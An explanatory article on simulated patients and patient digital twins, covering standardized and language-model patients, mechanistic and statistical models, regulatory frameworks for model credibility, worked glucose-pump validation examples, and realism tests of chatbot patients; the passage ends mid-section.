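# Simulated patients and patient digital twins: what validation would justify using them in place of real patients

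## What are simulated patients and patient digital twins, and what are they used for?

A patient surrogate takes the place of a real patient. It can be a person playing a part, a language model, or a computational model of a body or a disease. Medical schools use surrogates so that students can practise without hurting anyone. Developers test health chatbots on them, some hospitals plan treatment with them, and drug companies hope they will make clinical trials smaller.

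Four kinds of substitute for real patients are in use. Standardized patients are people, and language-model patients are chat programs. Mechanistic models compute how a body will behave from the physics and chemistry of its organs, and statistical models forecast what will happen to a patient from the records of earlier patients. The four have little in common beyond their purpose, and the same name is often used for more than one kind.

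### People and programs that play patients

A standardized patient is a person trained to play a patient consistently. Most accounts start in 1963 with Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces part of the idea to a neurology examination for which Barrows had supplied real patients. One of them, annoyed by a rough and hostile candidate, had retaliated by moving an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. If a patient could fake a neurological sign, a healthy person could presumably learn to. Barrows coached Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis based on a real patient at the county hospital. McWilliams learned to simulate the woman's paralysis, patchy loss of sensation, blind eye and anxiety, and Barrows gave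 her a checklist for recording what each student did.

Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice*, trace simulated patients to the 1950s and credit the physician Paula Stillman alongside Barrows. The method came into wide use. Canada and the United States built it into their national licensing examinations, and the review *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* found only eight of 195 accredited US medical school campuses that did not advertise its use.

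British writers often call a standardized patient a "simulated patient". Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017) note in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* that people use the two terms interchangeably, though some distinguish them. They reserve "standardized" for examinations, where the person playing the patient must behave the same way with every candidate, and "simulated" for teaching, where that person can adapt to the learner. "Virtual patient" is more ambiguous, because education researchers use it for a program that holds a conversation, while people who model clinical trials use it for one computed member of an imaginary cohort.

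A language-model patient is a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, instructed to answer as a patient with a given history and manner. Research on using them for testing clinical AI and for teaching has expanded rapidly since 2023, as *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education* describes. They are attractive because people who play patients are expensive to recruit, train and keep, while one program can serve a whole year group in an evening. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, a systematic review, reports that such systems still produce false or irrelevant content, a familiar weakness that may spoil the history the student is trying to take.

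Choosing what to compare simulated patients with is also a problem. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses dialogue from human players as its reference, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. The paper describes this reference as an imperfect gold standard. A language-model patient could match the players closely and still differ from real patients wherever the players do.

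### Models that compute and models that forecast

A mechanistic model is a set of equations for some part of the body, such as blood moving through an artery or insulin acting on blood sugar. To fit the model to one person, engineers adjust its parameters, such as the width of the artery or how far a unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose, until the output matches the person's scans and measurements. The biology in these models may be less well established than the physics. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Biomedical Research* (2024), Reinhard Laubenbacher of the University of Florida pointed out that data on humans are often sparse, so modellers frequently use data from mice or tissue cultures instead.

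A statistical model is fitted to the records of many earlier patients and needs no equations for the organs. It forecasts a new patient's trajectory, meaning the sequence of states, events or measurements over time. Jon Walsh, co-founder of Unlearn, described one such model in the National Academies' *Digital Twins* (2025). It takes data from a trial participant's first visit, before they receive any drug, and generates many possible futures for them. Analysts calculate the average and spread of those futures.

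The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) favours a data-centred model when data are plentiful and cover the conditions relevant to the decision, and an equation-centred model when predictions must go well beyond the data. Many medical systems combine the two.

### What counts as a digital twin

Loosely, a digital twin is a computational model of one particular patient, fitted to that patient's data. The term emerged at NASA around 2010 for simulations that would mirror the life of an individual flying vehicle, and it has since spread to cities, farms and people. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, adopted a stricter general definition. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a set of virtual constructs that mimics the structure,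 context and behaviour of a real system, is "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can predict, and informs decisions. The committee stressed that information must flow both ways. Data from the patient update the model, and the model's output changes what happens to the patient, either automatically or through a clinician who acts on it.

An artificial pancreas closes that loop. A sensor measures glucose continually, a controller calculates how much insulin the patient needs, a pump delivers it, and the model recalibrates as readings come in. Laubenbacher counted this as a true medical twin. For the heart, he based the distinction on how the technology is used. A hospital that images a patient's heart and simulates the blood flow once to decide about bypass surgery has a personalized model, which becomes a twin if the hospital keeps updating its calculations of risk and medication.

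In *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications and usage patterns*, Tudor, Shargo and colleagues (2025) examined 149 studies from 2017 to 2024 whose authors claimed to have built or evaluated a human digital twin, and found that 18 met the committee's definition.

| What the studies had actually built | Studies |
|---|---|
| Model of one patient, with no updating and no role in decisions | 56 |
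| Model of one patient, with no updating, for a single decision | 31 |
| Digital twin whose recommendations a human carries out | 17 |
| Digital twin that acts on the patient automatically | 1 |
| Digital shadow: data flow from patient to model but not back | 14 |
| General model of an organ or process, not of one patient | 15 |
| Cohort of virtual patients | 15 |

Even the figure of eighteen makes the field look slightly better than it is, because eight of those were metabolic studies that shared three models. However, many of the 149 papers predate the definition, and a model can still serve its purpose well without meeting it.

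Many products sold to drug trial sponsors as twins are one-off forecasts from baseline data, the measurements that staff take when a person enters a study. *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (Move the Needle, 2026) explains that "twin" in this setting need not mean a virtual body or a stream of data from wearable sensors. Such a forecast is not a twin under the strict definition, but a trial analyst who wants to adjust for how sick people were at the start needs a forecast that stays fixed from that point. Updating it with measurements taken after treatment began would mix the drug's effects into the adjustment.

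### Checking a surrogate

Verification means checking that software solves its equations or follows its instructions correctly. For an artery model, engineers can run a case that mathematicians have solved exactly and compare the answers. For a language-model patient, a tester might check that a character with a penicillin allergy never denies it. Verification doesn't involve real patients, so a fully verified program can still be wrong about people.

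Validation is comparing the outputs with observations of the real thing. The definition that the National Academies adopted includes the words "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", which matters because agreement with reality that is close enough for teaching may be far too loose for surgery. Uncertainty quantification is estimating how far an output could be wrong and from which causes, such as a blurred scan or an equation that leaves something out. Only two of the 149 studies that Tudor and colleagues reviewed explicitly mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

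Some outputs are hard to validate because nobody can observe what they describe. One example is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. If a woman has an operation, the following year without it never happens, so there is no real outcome to compare with a model's prediction for that year.

A randomised trial avoids this difficulty by comparing groups. Researchers randomly assign each participant to the new treatment or to a control group, which receives a placebo or the usual care. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely reason. The result is an average effect, so it does not show how any one participant would have fared in the other group.

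### What the surrogates are for, and who pays when they are wrong

How risky a surrogate is depends on what it is used for. *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins* (Vallée, 2026) gives the example of a three-dimensional heart model that may be fine for explaining an operation but needs much stronger evidence once someone uses it to select therapy. Regulators call a model's stated role its "context of use" and its potential to contribute to a harmful decision "model risk".

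In training, a bad surrogate teaches bad habits. Students who practise on patients who always volunteer the important symptom may never learn to ask about it. They lose some time, but the greater harm is to patients they treat years later, who cannot trace it back to the training. In a licensing examination, a badly played case can harm the candidate directly by causing them to fail.

When simulated patients are used to test a health chatbot, a flaw in the simulation can harm everyone who later relies on the chatbot. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients with assigned personas to evaluate language models that explain discharge instructions, before hospitals deploy them. If the simulated patients are more articulate than the public, or slower to lose patience, a poor chatbot will pass. If they are unrealistically difficult, they would keep a useful chatbot off the market, and that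 loss is harder to notice.

When a model helps choose one patient's treatment, an error can quickly harm that patient, who may have an operation she did not need or miss one she did. Hospitals are investing in this use. Vall d'Hebron Hospital in Barcelona has 11.7 million euros for a three-year project to build twins of organs and biological processes. Its clinical director of diagnostic radiology said in Xinhua's *Spanish hospital to develop human digital twins to predict disease progression* (2026) that such replicas can simulate which treatment would work best for a person. That claim is counterfactual, so it raises the difficulties just described.

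Using forecasts to support a trial's control group is attractive because trials are slow and expensive. *Causal inference and digital twins* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Peck and colleagues, 2026) reports that late-stage trials frequently cost more than $500 million. A cautious use of forecasts is to help analysts account for differences between participants who have already been randomly assigned. A poor forecast then mostly wastes effort, though it can leave a trial too small to detect a real benefit. Forecasts can also replace some of the control patients, in which case their errors directly affect the result. Move the Needle notes that if usual care has improved since the model's data were collected, a new medicine could look better than it is. That mistake would harm future patients and whoever buys the drug, while the company selling it might benefit.

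Replacing a trial altogether means running an in silico trial, in which every participant is a computer model. No real person receives the treatment, so the trial produces no patient outcomes that could contradict the model, and a serious error might surface only among the people treated afterwards. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* presents these trials as a complement to conventional testing. It cites a count of 202 publications and 48 registered trials that involved in silico methods. Of these, 76 publications and 19 trials directly concerned drug development.

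### One patient, four surrogates

Teresa is an invented 58-year-old bus driver. Her chest tightens when she climbs stairs and eases when she rests. She blames indigestion, and she will not mention that her father died of a heart attack at 50 unless somebody asks.

A standardized patient can learn all of this and act it out for a student, then report whether the student asked about the father and whether the question felt kind or brusque. But any pulse the student takes comes from the actor's own arteries, so the performance can't help determine whether Teresa needs a stent, the small tube that holds a narrowed artery open.

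A language model given the same history can play Teresa for a thousand students in one evening. A developer can have a chatbot advise this simulated Teresa, check whether it recommends urgent care, and repeat the test with a Teresa who is terse, frightened or vague about dates. But the developer cannot assume that real patients are terse or vague in the same way. The program will also answer questions it has no basis for answering. If asked whether the new tablets helped, it will reply fluently without modeling their effect on her arteries.

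Teresa needs a mechanistic model for her artery. According to Charles Taylor, who started the company HeartFlow to sell such models, only about one in five people who arrive at an emergency room with chest pain has diseased coronary arteries, and it is hard to tell which of them need more than medication. The direct test is to thread a pressure wire into the heart's arteries and divide the pressure beyond the narrowing by the pressure in the aorta. Taylor told the National Academies that a ratio above 0.8 means medication will suffice, while one below 0.75 calls for a procedure to restore blood flow. His method builds a model of the arteries from a CT scan, infers the patient's physiology from their shape, and computes the ratio without the wire. A cardiologist can therefore use the model to estimate the current pressure in Teresa's arteries. The ratio alone can't predict whether she will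 take her tablets or when she might have a heart attack, which typically begins when a fatty deposit ruptures and a clot forms.

A statistical model might put Teresa's risk of a heart attack over five years at 12 percent, based on factors such as her age, blood pressure and smoking. Researchers can test such forecasts by checking whether about twelve of every hundred patients with the same forecast have a heart attack. It is harder to predict what her risk would be with a stent. The records include patients with stents, but doctors chose those patients, often because they looked sicker, so a model that only learns the pattern in the records could make stents appear to cause heart attacks. Even if Teresa has the stent and is well five years later, her outcome doesn't show whether the stent was responsible, because nobody can observe what would have happened if she had taken tablets instead.

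## How much evidence does each use require?

Engineers and regulators take much the same approach, asking for testing in proportion to the harm a model could do if it were wrong. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published this method in 2018 as V&V 40 (short for verification and validation), a standard for computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on the standard in its 2023 advice to device makers, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions*. The agency noted there that companies often gave no clear reason for believing their models.

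Drug regulators followed in January 2026, when the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, finished one on modelling. The FDA issued it that June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). Some of its concepts come from V&V 40, according to a footnote. All of these documents are non-binding advice.

### From the question to the risk rating

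A company that follows M15 fills in a table. The first row is the question of interest, which the model will help to answer. This question should be narrow and about the world, not the model. In the FDA's webinar on its device guidance (2024, under the same title), agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan gave "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. A model can help more with whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst load engineers expect.

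The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, describes a hypothetical case. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The question of interest is which participants can safely skip the hospital stay, and the company now wants to use an AI model to identify those at low risk.

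The company then states the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question. It describes the model, the data behind it, and any other evidence that will inform the answer. For Drug A, the model sorts people by their laboratory values and other baseline characteristics, and nothing else informs the decision. If the company later has a second question, M15 recommends a second table, even for the same model.

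Model influence is how much weight the model's output carries relative to the other evidence. The company rates it low, medium or high and gives reasons. If the output is the only evidence for the decision, as with Drug A, the influence is high.

The team rates the consequence of a wrong decision separately, combining how severe the harm would be with how likely it is to follow. Pathmanathan stressed that this rating has nothing to do with the model. The team should consider what would happen to the patient if the answer were wrong for any reason. A participant in the Drug A trial might have a life-threatening reaction at home, so the consequence is high.

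Model risk combines influence and consequence, and for Drug A it is high. The FDA's draft contrasts this with a factory that uses an AI camera to check the fill volume in vials of Drug B. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is also high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample from every batch, so the camera's influence is low and its model risk is medium. A company can therefore lower a model's risk by gathering other evidence, without changing the model.

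When the two ratings differ, M15 lets a company base the result on whichever matters more, provided it explains why. A team could therefore defend "high" for the vial camera, which the FDA's draft rates "medium".

The same reasoning applies to patients simulated by a language model. If a developer releases a chatbot because it did well with simulated patients, those patients have a high influence on the decision. A supervised pilot with real patients would lower that influence. The consequence of a wrong decision depends on what the chatbot does, and is much greater if it gives advice about chest pain than if it changes appointments.

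Model impact, which is easily confused with model risk, measures how far a company's plan departs from what regulators normally expect. A plan to submit a simulation where regulators usually want a clinical study has high impact, even if a wrong answer would hurt nobody. High impact is mostly a reason to talk to the regulator early.

The last item to settle before testing is the technical criteria, which are the results the model must achieve to count as evidence on this question. The company explains how these criteria fit the model risk. M15 recommends writing them into an analysis plan before anyone opens the data or runs the analysis.

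### What counts as evidence

M15 divides the testing into verification, validation and applicability. To validate a model, the company compares it with data and with existing knowledge of the drug and the disease, and varies the assumptions to see how much the answer depends on them. Applicability is whether the data and the model are adequate for the intended use. A glucose model might closely match readings from adults in a research clinic, but that gives little support for using it in pregnant women, whose response to insulin changes as pregnancy progresses.

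M15 encourages external validation (testing on independent data) and calls it essential in some cases. It leaves the company and the regulator to agree on which cases.

The FDA's 2023 device guidance has more detail on the kinds of evidence, though it covers only mechanistic models. V&V 40 implicitly assumed that engineers would validate a model on a laboratory bench. That works for questions such as how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, which would be very hard to measure inside a patient. It works less well for a model of the patient. The FDA therefore widened the list, and Pathmanathan's slides (2024) give eight kinds of evidence:

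- tests of the code for bugs
- the model's fit to data that engineers used to tune it
- comparison with bench experiments
- comparison with measurements in animals or people
- comparison of a whole set of virtual patients with a real population
- behaviour that emerges from the model although nobody built it in, and that also occurs in reality
- arguments that the equations and assumptions are plausible
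- estimates of numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of the intended use

The kinds of evidence differ in strength, though their order is not a ranking. A good fit to the tuning data is weak support, because the engineers adjusted the model until it fitted. The FDA recommends that every submission include checks of the code and of numerical error, along with some evidence that the model reproduces the real world.

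The company chooses how rigorous each kind of evidence should be. For a bench experiment, it might test one sample, several samples, or enough for a meaningful statistical comparison. A medium model risk would justify testing several samples.

The FDA's AI draft has seven steps. In the first three, which are familiar, the company defines the question, defines the context of use and assesses the risk. It then writes a plan for testing the model, carries it out, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. The plan differs from one for a mechanistic model because an AI model is built from data. The company has to describe the training data and show that the test data are independent, for instance because they come from another trial or another health system. If a person will act on the output, the company should test the person and the model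 together.

If a model falls short, the draft gives the company five options. The company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, put controls in place to limit harm, try another modelling approach, or abandon or revise the context of use.

### One glucose model, two uses

Suppose a company has equations that predict blood glucose from meals, insulin and recent readings. It first uses them to decide how many people to enrol in a trial of a new insulin. Later it puts the same equations into a pump that sets one patient's dose overnight. The ratings and limits below are illustrative, and another team could justify slightly different ones. Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

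| | Planning a trial | Setting one patient's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | How many participants does the trial need? | How much insulin should the pump give this patient now? |
| Context of use | The model simulates a group; results from an earlier small trial also inform the number | The model forecasts one person's glucose, and the pump acts on it while the patient sleeps |
| Model influence | Medium | High |
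| Consequence of a wrong decision | Medium: the trial could miss a real benefit | High: too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Model impact | Low, since a real trial follows | High if the company offers simulation in place of a clinical study |
| Technical criterion | Predicted spread within 10 percent of the real spread | Forecast too high by more than 40 mg/dL on fewer than 1 night in 1,000 |
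| Validation data | Group results from an earlier trial | Each patient's forecasts against that patient's own readings, including during illness and after exercise |

The spread matters to a trial planner because the number of participants a trial needs grows with the square of the spread. If the model predicts a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 40 mg/dL and the real figure is 50, a trial planned for 200 people needs about 313. If the prediction is only 10 percent too low, the trial needs about a quarter more people than planned, which a cautious company can allow for.

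The pump's limit is calculated differently. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the pump's target is 110. It forecasts 160 and gives one unit. If the patient's glucose would really have been 120, it falls to 70, the edge of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). In this simple case, glucose ends up as far below the target as the forecast was too high, so a forecast more than 40 mg/dL too high would cause hypoglycaemia. A real pump takes new readings and can cut back the insulin, so its maker could argue for a looser limit.

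The limit also determines how much data the company needs. If it observes n independent nights with no dangerous error, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 such nights. It needs more if many of the nights come from the same few people, because errors for the same person tend to be similar.

Comparing virtual patients with a real population is legitimate evidence for planning a trial, but it can't show that the model is right about any one person. The company therefore couldn't reuse the evidence from the trial to justify using the model in a pump. A model could correctly predict that 50 of 100 people would have a glucose of 120 at three in the morning and 50 would have 160, yet assign half of each group the wrong value. The average and spread would be exactly right, but 25 of the people at 120 would have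 a forecast of 160, and a pump acting on those forecasts would take each of them to the edge of hypoglycaemia.

The pump also needs different verification because its software has to work at night, on a small processor, with a sensor that sometimes drops out. A company planning a trial, by contrast, can rerun a simulation that looks odd. In *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins*, Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues name closed-loop insulin pumps among the cases where these checks matter most, because the device acts without waiting for a clinician.

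### Calibration

A pump could hold back insulin whenever its forecast is uncertain, but this only helps if the stated uncertainty is right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. (Engineers also use the word for tuning a model's parameters to fit data, which is a different thing.)

Many models give a range with each forecast. A 90 percent prediction interval of 130 to 190 mg/dL means that the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the real value falling in that range. To check this, the company collects 100 forecasts and counts how many of the intervals contain the real value. The count should be about 90. If it is only 70, the model is overconfident.

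Chance is not a plausible explanation. If the intervals had 90 percent coverage and the outcomes were independent, between 84 and 96 of the 100 readings would usually fall inside their intervals. That range would not apply if all the readings came from one patient on one night, because a single cause, such as a late meal, could push dozens of them outside their intervals.

We can also use the count to estimate how much too narrow the intervals are. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, an interval that catches 70 percent of outcomes needs to be about 1.6 times as wide to catch 90 percent. A range of plus or minus 30 mg/dL should have been plus or minus 48. The wider range includes errors of more than 40 mg/dL, which are dangerous for the patient in the example. A pump relying on the narrow range would not hold back insulin to guard against them.

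A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated where it matters. Suppose 80 of the 100 readings are taken during the day and 20 at night, and the model's 90% intervals contain 78 of the daytime readings but only 12 of the night readings. Overall coverage is 90%, as it should be, but the model misses 40% of the night readings. A company validating an overnight pump should assess night readings separately, and decide to do so before it sees the results.

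The company needs intervals that are both calibrated and narrow enough for the decision. If a model gave every patient a range of 40 to 400 mg/dL, that range might contain nearly every reading but would be no help in choosing a dose.

### Models that keep changing

So far, the model the company tests has been the model patients get. A digital twin in the strict sense differs because it changes with each new batch of data. Sel and colleagues, who discuss twins for heart disease and cancer, point out that validating one version does not guarantee that later versions will be safe or effective.

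The National Academies use the example of a cancer patient to argue that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification have to continue for as long as a digital twin is in use, because the patient and the tumour keep changing and the way staff collect data can change too. Suppose doctors have a twin of a patient's brain tumour, fitted to her MRI scans, that forecasts how the tumour will respond to radiotherapy. After several weeks of treatment, the surviving cells may be the ones most resistant to radiation, so a response rate learned from the early scans would be too optimistic. Radiation can also cause swelling that looks like tumour growth on a scan, and updating the twin with that scan could make its forecasts less accurate. The data could also change because the hospital has bought a new scanner.

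Sel and colleagues add that a patient may stop meeting the conditions for which developers validated the model. For example, her disease may have progressed to a stage that few people in the validation data had reached. The twin will still produce a forecast for her, so somebody has to define those conditions in advance and check whether she still meets them.

Each new scan lets the team test the twin with little extra work. Before updating the twin, they can compare the scan with its last forecast and record any error. Developers can also replay earlier patients' records, let the twin update as it would have done at the time, and score every forecast along the way. Replaying the records tests the updating procedure as well as a single version of the model.

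A twin of a single patient is hard to validate because she may have only a handful of scans. Suppose the twin is overconfident, and its 90 percent intervals contain only 70 percent of outcomes. The chance that five scans all fall inside their intervals is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so roughly one such twin in six would have a perfect record after five scans. Her scans also can only be used to check predictions for the treatment she received.

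Sel and colleagues ask how often a team should revalidate its model but don't give an interval. The FDA's AI draft ties the frequency to risk. It recommends that companies monitor the model's performance throughout its use and decide beforehand what would trigger a retest. A large enough change may mean retraining the model and testing it again. The draft's example is a drug factory, where a problem might take weeks to build up. An insulin pump can hurt someone within hours, so a monthly review would come too late. A sensible design would continually count the model's recent misses and switch to a fixed, cautious dose when there are too many.

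Constant checking is also expensive. Sel and colleagues warn that the burden could leave twins running for periods without proper validation. One alternative is to freeze the model and release updates only after testing them, though its forecasts would then be slightly out of date. For the tumour twin, a model that is a few weeks behind may be useless, in which case the hospital would have to pay for constant checking.

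### The missing pass mark

The method requires more rigorous testing for riskier models, but no document sets a score that a model must reach. Pathmanathan said the 2023 device guidance does not cover the specific level of credibility that a submission needs. At the FDA's webinar, an engineer asked how to choose a target for a risk between two levels. Pathmanathan answered that the higher level was the default but that a company could try to justify any level. His colleague Brent Craven added that V&V 40 has no way to quantify credibility, and that "it's often a justification".

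This leaves a lot of room for a company that wants its model accepted. The company proposes its own risk ratings, and a lower rating means less work. The levels of rigour can also mislead, because testing many samples shows effort even when the results are poor. If the model misses a goal, the company can still argue afterwards that the evidence is adequate. Regulators can reject all of these arguments, but they have no agreed number to cite.

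The usual answer is that a universal pass mark would make no sense, and the glucose model supports this. The trial planner's limit applies to the spread of a group, while the pump's limit applies to the errors for one person, so no single score could cover both. Even for one quantity, the same error can be harmless for a patient whose glucose is 250 and dangerous for one at 90. Sel and colleagues argue that what counts as "good enough" should depend on the application. They also think that doctors may reasonably accept more uncertainty where existing treatments work poorly, just as doctors already do in the first trials of a new drug.

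That is a good reason to leave the number out of a general standard, but not out of a company's plan. Both limits in the glucose example came from simple arithmetic about the decision, which the company could have done before collecting any data. Suppose the pump's maker set its limit at 1 dangerous night in 1,000 and then observed 3. It might argue that all three patients woke up and ate something, and that the limit had been too strict. The argument might be right, but if a company can move the limit after seeing the results, its model will never fail. M15 comes close to solving this by recommending that companies set their criteria before the analysis and justify any later change. But this is only a recommendation, and each company still writes its own criteria.

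Sel and colleagues want medical specialists to agree on the thresholds instead. For example, diabetes specialists could decide how many dangerous overnight forecasts are tolerable for any insulin pump, so every manufacturer would know the limit before it started testing.

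## How are language-model patients built, and what do realism tests show?

Developers of language-model patients mostly rely on realism tests, in which people rate how plausible a simulated patient is or try to tell it from a real one. They rely on human judgment because no instrument gives the right answer for a conversation, whereas an engineer can compare a glucose forecast with a blood reading.

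### From a case file to a conversation

Developers start with a case file. For *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues filled in a template with each patient's main complaint, symptoms, medicines, family history, smoking and other details. They gave the completed template to GPT-4o as a prompt, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. In the same prompt, they told the model to open with the main complaint and to mention other symptoms only when they were relevant or the doctor asked.

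No file covers everything a doctor might ask, so the model was prompted to make up a suitable answer when the template had a gap. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, forbids this. If the source case doesn't mention allergies, the patient can't claim to have none. An invented occupation does little harm when a student is practising an interview, but an invented allergy could make good advice look dangerous when a grader is checking a chatbot's advice against the case.

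*PersonaChatBench* also withholds part of the case from the patient model. It separates the patient's opening message, a private list of facts and the scoring material, which usually includes the diagnosis. A model given Teresa's angina diagnosis might recite the textbook symptoms, whereas the real Teresa thinks she has indigestion.

The second ingredient is a persona, which sets the patient's manner. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems acting as family doctors, varies the patient's personality, command of the language, memory of their own history and degree of confusion. *DischargeBench* adds health literacy, the patient's ability to interpret medical information. A developer can see what difference the manner makes by changing the persona while keeping the history fixed.

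Developers can invent personas or base them on observation. For *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests chatbots that advise people where to seek care, local staff compared the personas with samples of earlier users' conversations. The personas for an Indian service wrote in Hindi, Punjabi or a mixture of Hindi and English. The developers revised the simulated conversations until the staff found them representative. This is a sensible way to build personas, but the staff's final approval is weak evidence of realism because the developers kept revising until they got it.

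The third ingredient is a set of rules for what the patient discloses and when. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) gives each fact about a psychiatric patient one of four disclosure levels. The patient can volunteer the fact, mention it when the topic comes up, reveal it only when asked directly, or withhold it at first because it is sensitive. Teresa might volunteer the tightness in her chest, mention indigestion when causes come up, and reveal her father's heart attack only if the doctor asks. She might hide her fear of losing her bus driver's licence until she trusts the doctor.

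A language model also retains nothing between replies, so the software has to send it the earlier dialogue each time, which takes a lot of processing. Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, found that interviews about a cough took nearly three times as much processing as interviews about diabetes, although the dialogue was only 28 percent longer. The cough interviews had many more short questions, and the software had to resend the earlier dialogue with each one.

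*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* uses a method that needs less computation. The model receives the patient's profile, the last ten messages, and a running summary of what the patient has said, is still concealing, and feels. The software updates the summary after every four turns by the doctor, or eight messages counting the patient's replies, so it can record each detail before that detail leaves the ten-message window. If the summary omits a detail, the patient may later contradict herself.

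Developers can describe a simulated patient's emotions in the prompt or model them separately, as *EmoPatient* (2026) does in a simulator for practising conversations with dying patients. The paper argues that most designs improve consistency or teaching value without making emotional change a main goal.

### Three designs

*Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) simulates patients for trainees in cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Trainees must learn to work out a patient's "cognitive model", an eight-part diagram that runs from past events and core beliefs (such as "I am unlovable") to the thoughts, emotions and behaviour that a particular situation sets off. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these diagrams, drawing on summaries of therapy transcripts and their own experience. GPT-4 then played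 a patient based on one of these diagrams, using one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential or eager to please. After the session, trainees could compare their own diagram with the original.

*Simulated patient systems are intelligent when powered by large language model-based AI agents* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes AIPatient, a system that focuses on factual accuracy. Its developers used a language model to turn 1,500 records from an American database of intensive-care patients into a graph, in which each fact is a point and each relationship is a link. If a record includes the fact that both parents died of strokes, the graph links the patient to the parents and the parents to stroke. Six language-model components answer each question together. Two find the relevant facts, two reason about the question and check the retrieved facts, and two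 phrase the reply and update the summary of the conversation. The component that phrases the reply also applies one of 32 personality types, which combine high and low levels of five traits.

Yu and colleagues tested the system with 524 questions about the records. It answered 94 percent correctly, compared with 69 percent for a version without the graph and the reasoning steps. On family and social history, the figures were 86 and 13 percent. These tests are mostly verification, since they check that the program repeats its records faithfully. The records are doctors' notes, which leave out whatever the patient concealed and much of how the patient talked.

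In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) started by analysing 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Most of the team work at Verily Health, which has its own health assistant. Their simulator has separate models for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. For Teresa, these might be chest tightness on the stairs, fear, a habit of playing things down, and short messages with no punctuation. A developer could make her calmer without changing her symptoms or writing style.

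Each design suits some uses better than others. Trainee therapists need a simulated patient with consistent beliefs, while students practising history-taking need one who gives consistent facts. The Matos simulator is the most likely to resemble people who type to a chatbot, but that is no particular reason to think it resembles the same people in a consulting room, where the doctor can also see physical reactions such as wincing.

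### Telling simulated patients from human ones

Matos and colleagues asked 15 people to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and the participants were right 55 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, guessing would give 50 percent. This is the most relevant realism test here because it compared simulated patients with real ones.

Whether guessing could explain 55 percent accuracy depends on the number of judgements. With 100, graders who were guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five. With 1,500 independent judgements, guessing would be very unlikely to produce that score, so the graders must have noticed something, though they would still have been wrong nearly half the time.

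The score also depends on who is judging. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Dallas, built 44 language-model patients with respiratory complaints and showed 50 psychology undergraduates ten dialogues with human players and ten with the program. Half the students received no help and were also right 55 percent of the time. The other half received a short hint that computers tend to be more formal, avoid "um" and repeat themselves less, and were right 68 percent of the time.

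The Texas paper treats its program as having passed the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human, because students identified fewer than half of the program's dialogues. This is too generous, because the students called most dialogues human. A judge who called every dialogue human would identify none of the program's, however different they were from the human ones. Without the hint, the students called 78 percent of the human dialogues and 68 percent of the program's human, a gap of 10 points. With the hint, the gap was 36 points.

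The abstract refers to "real patients", but resident doctors played the patients and senior medical students interviewed them. A doctor playing a patient knows which details matter and has no illness to fear, so the test could show at most that the program resembles a doctor playing a patient. The program also answered questions already asked in the original interviews, so the interviewer never had to respond to anything odd it said.

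Two clinical educators checked 21 of the Texas transcripts more closely. They judged about 97 percent of the turns successful and found false or fabricated content in 2.8 percent. With about 52 turns per interview, that is roughly one and a half turns with such content in each interview.

### Ratings by students and clinicians

AIPatient's developers compared it with trained volunteers who had no medical background. Twenty medical students each interviewed the program and a volunteer about the same two cases, through a text interface that hid which was which. On a five-point scale, the students rated the program 4.37 for believable emotion and the volunteers 3.74. Most of the other differences in fidelity were small enough to be due to chance.

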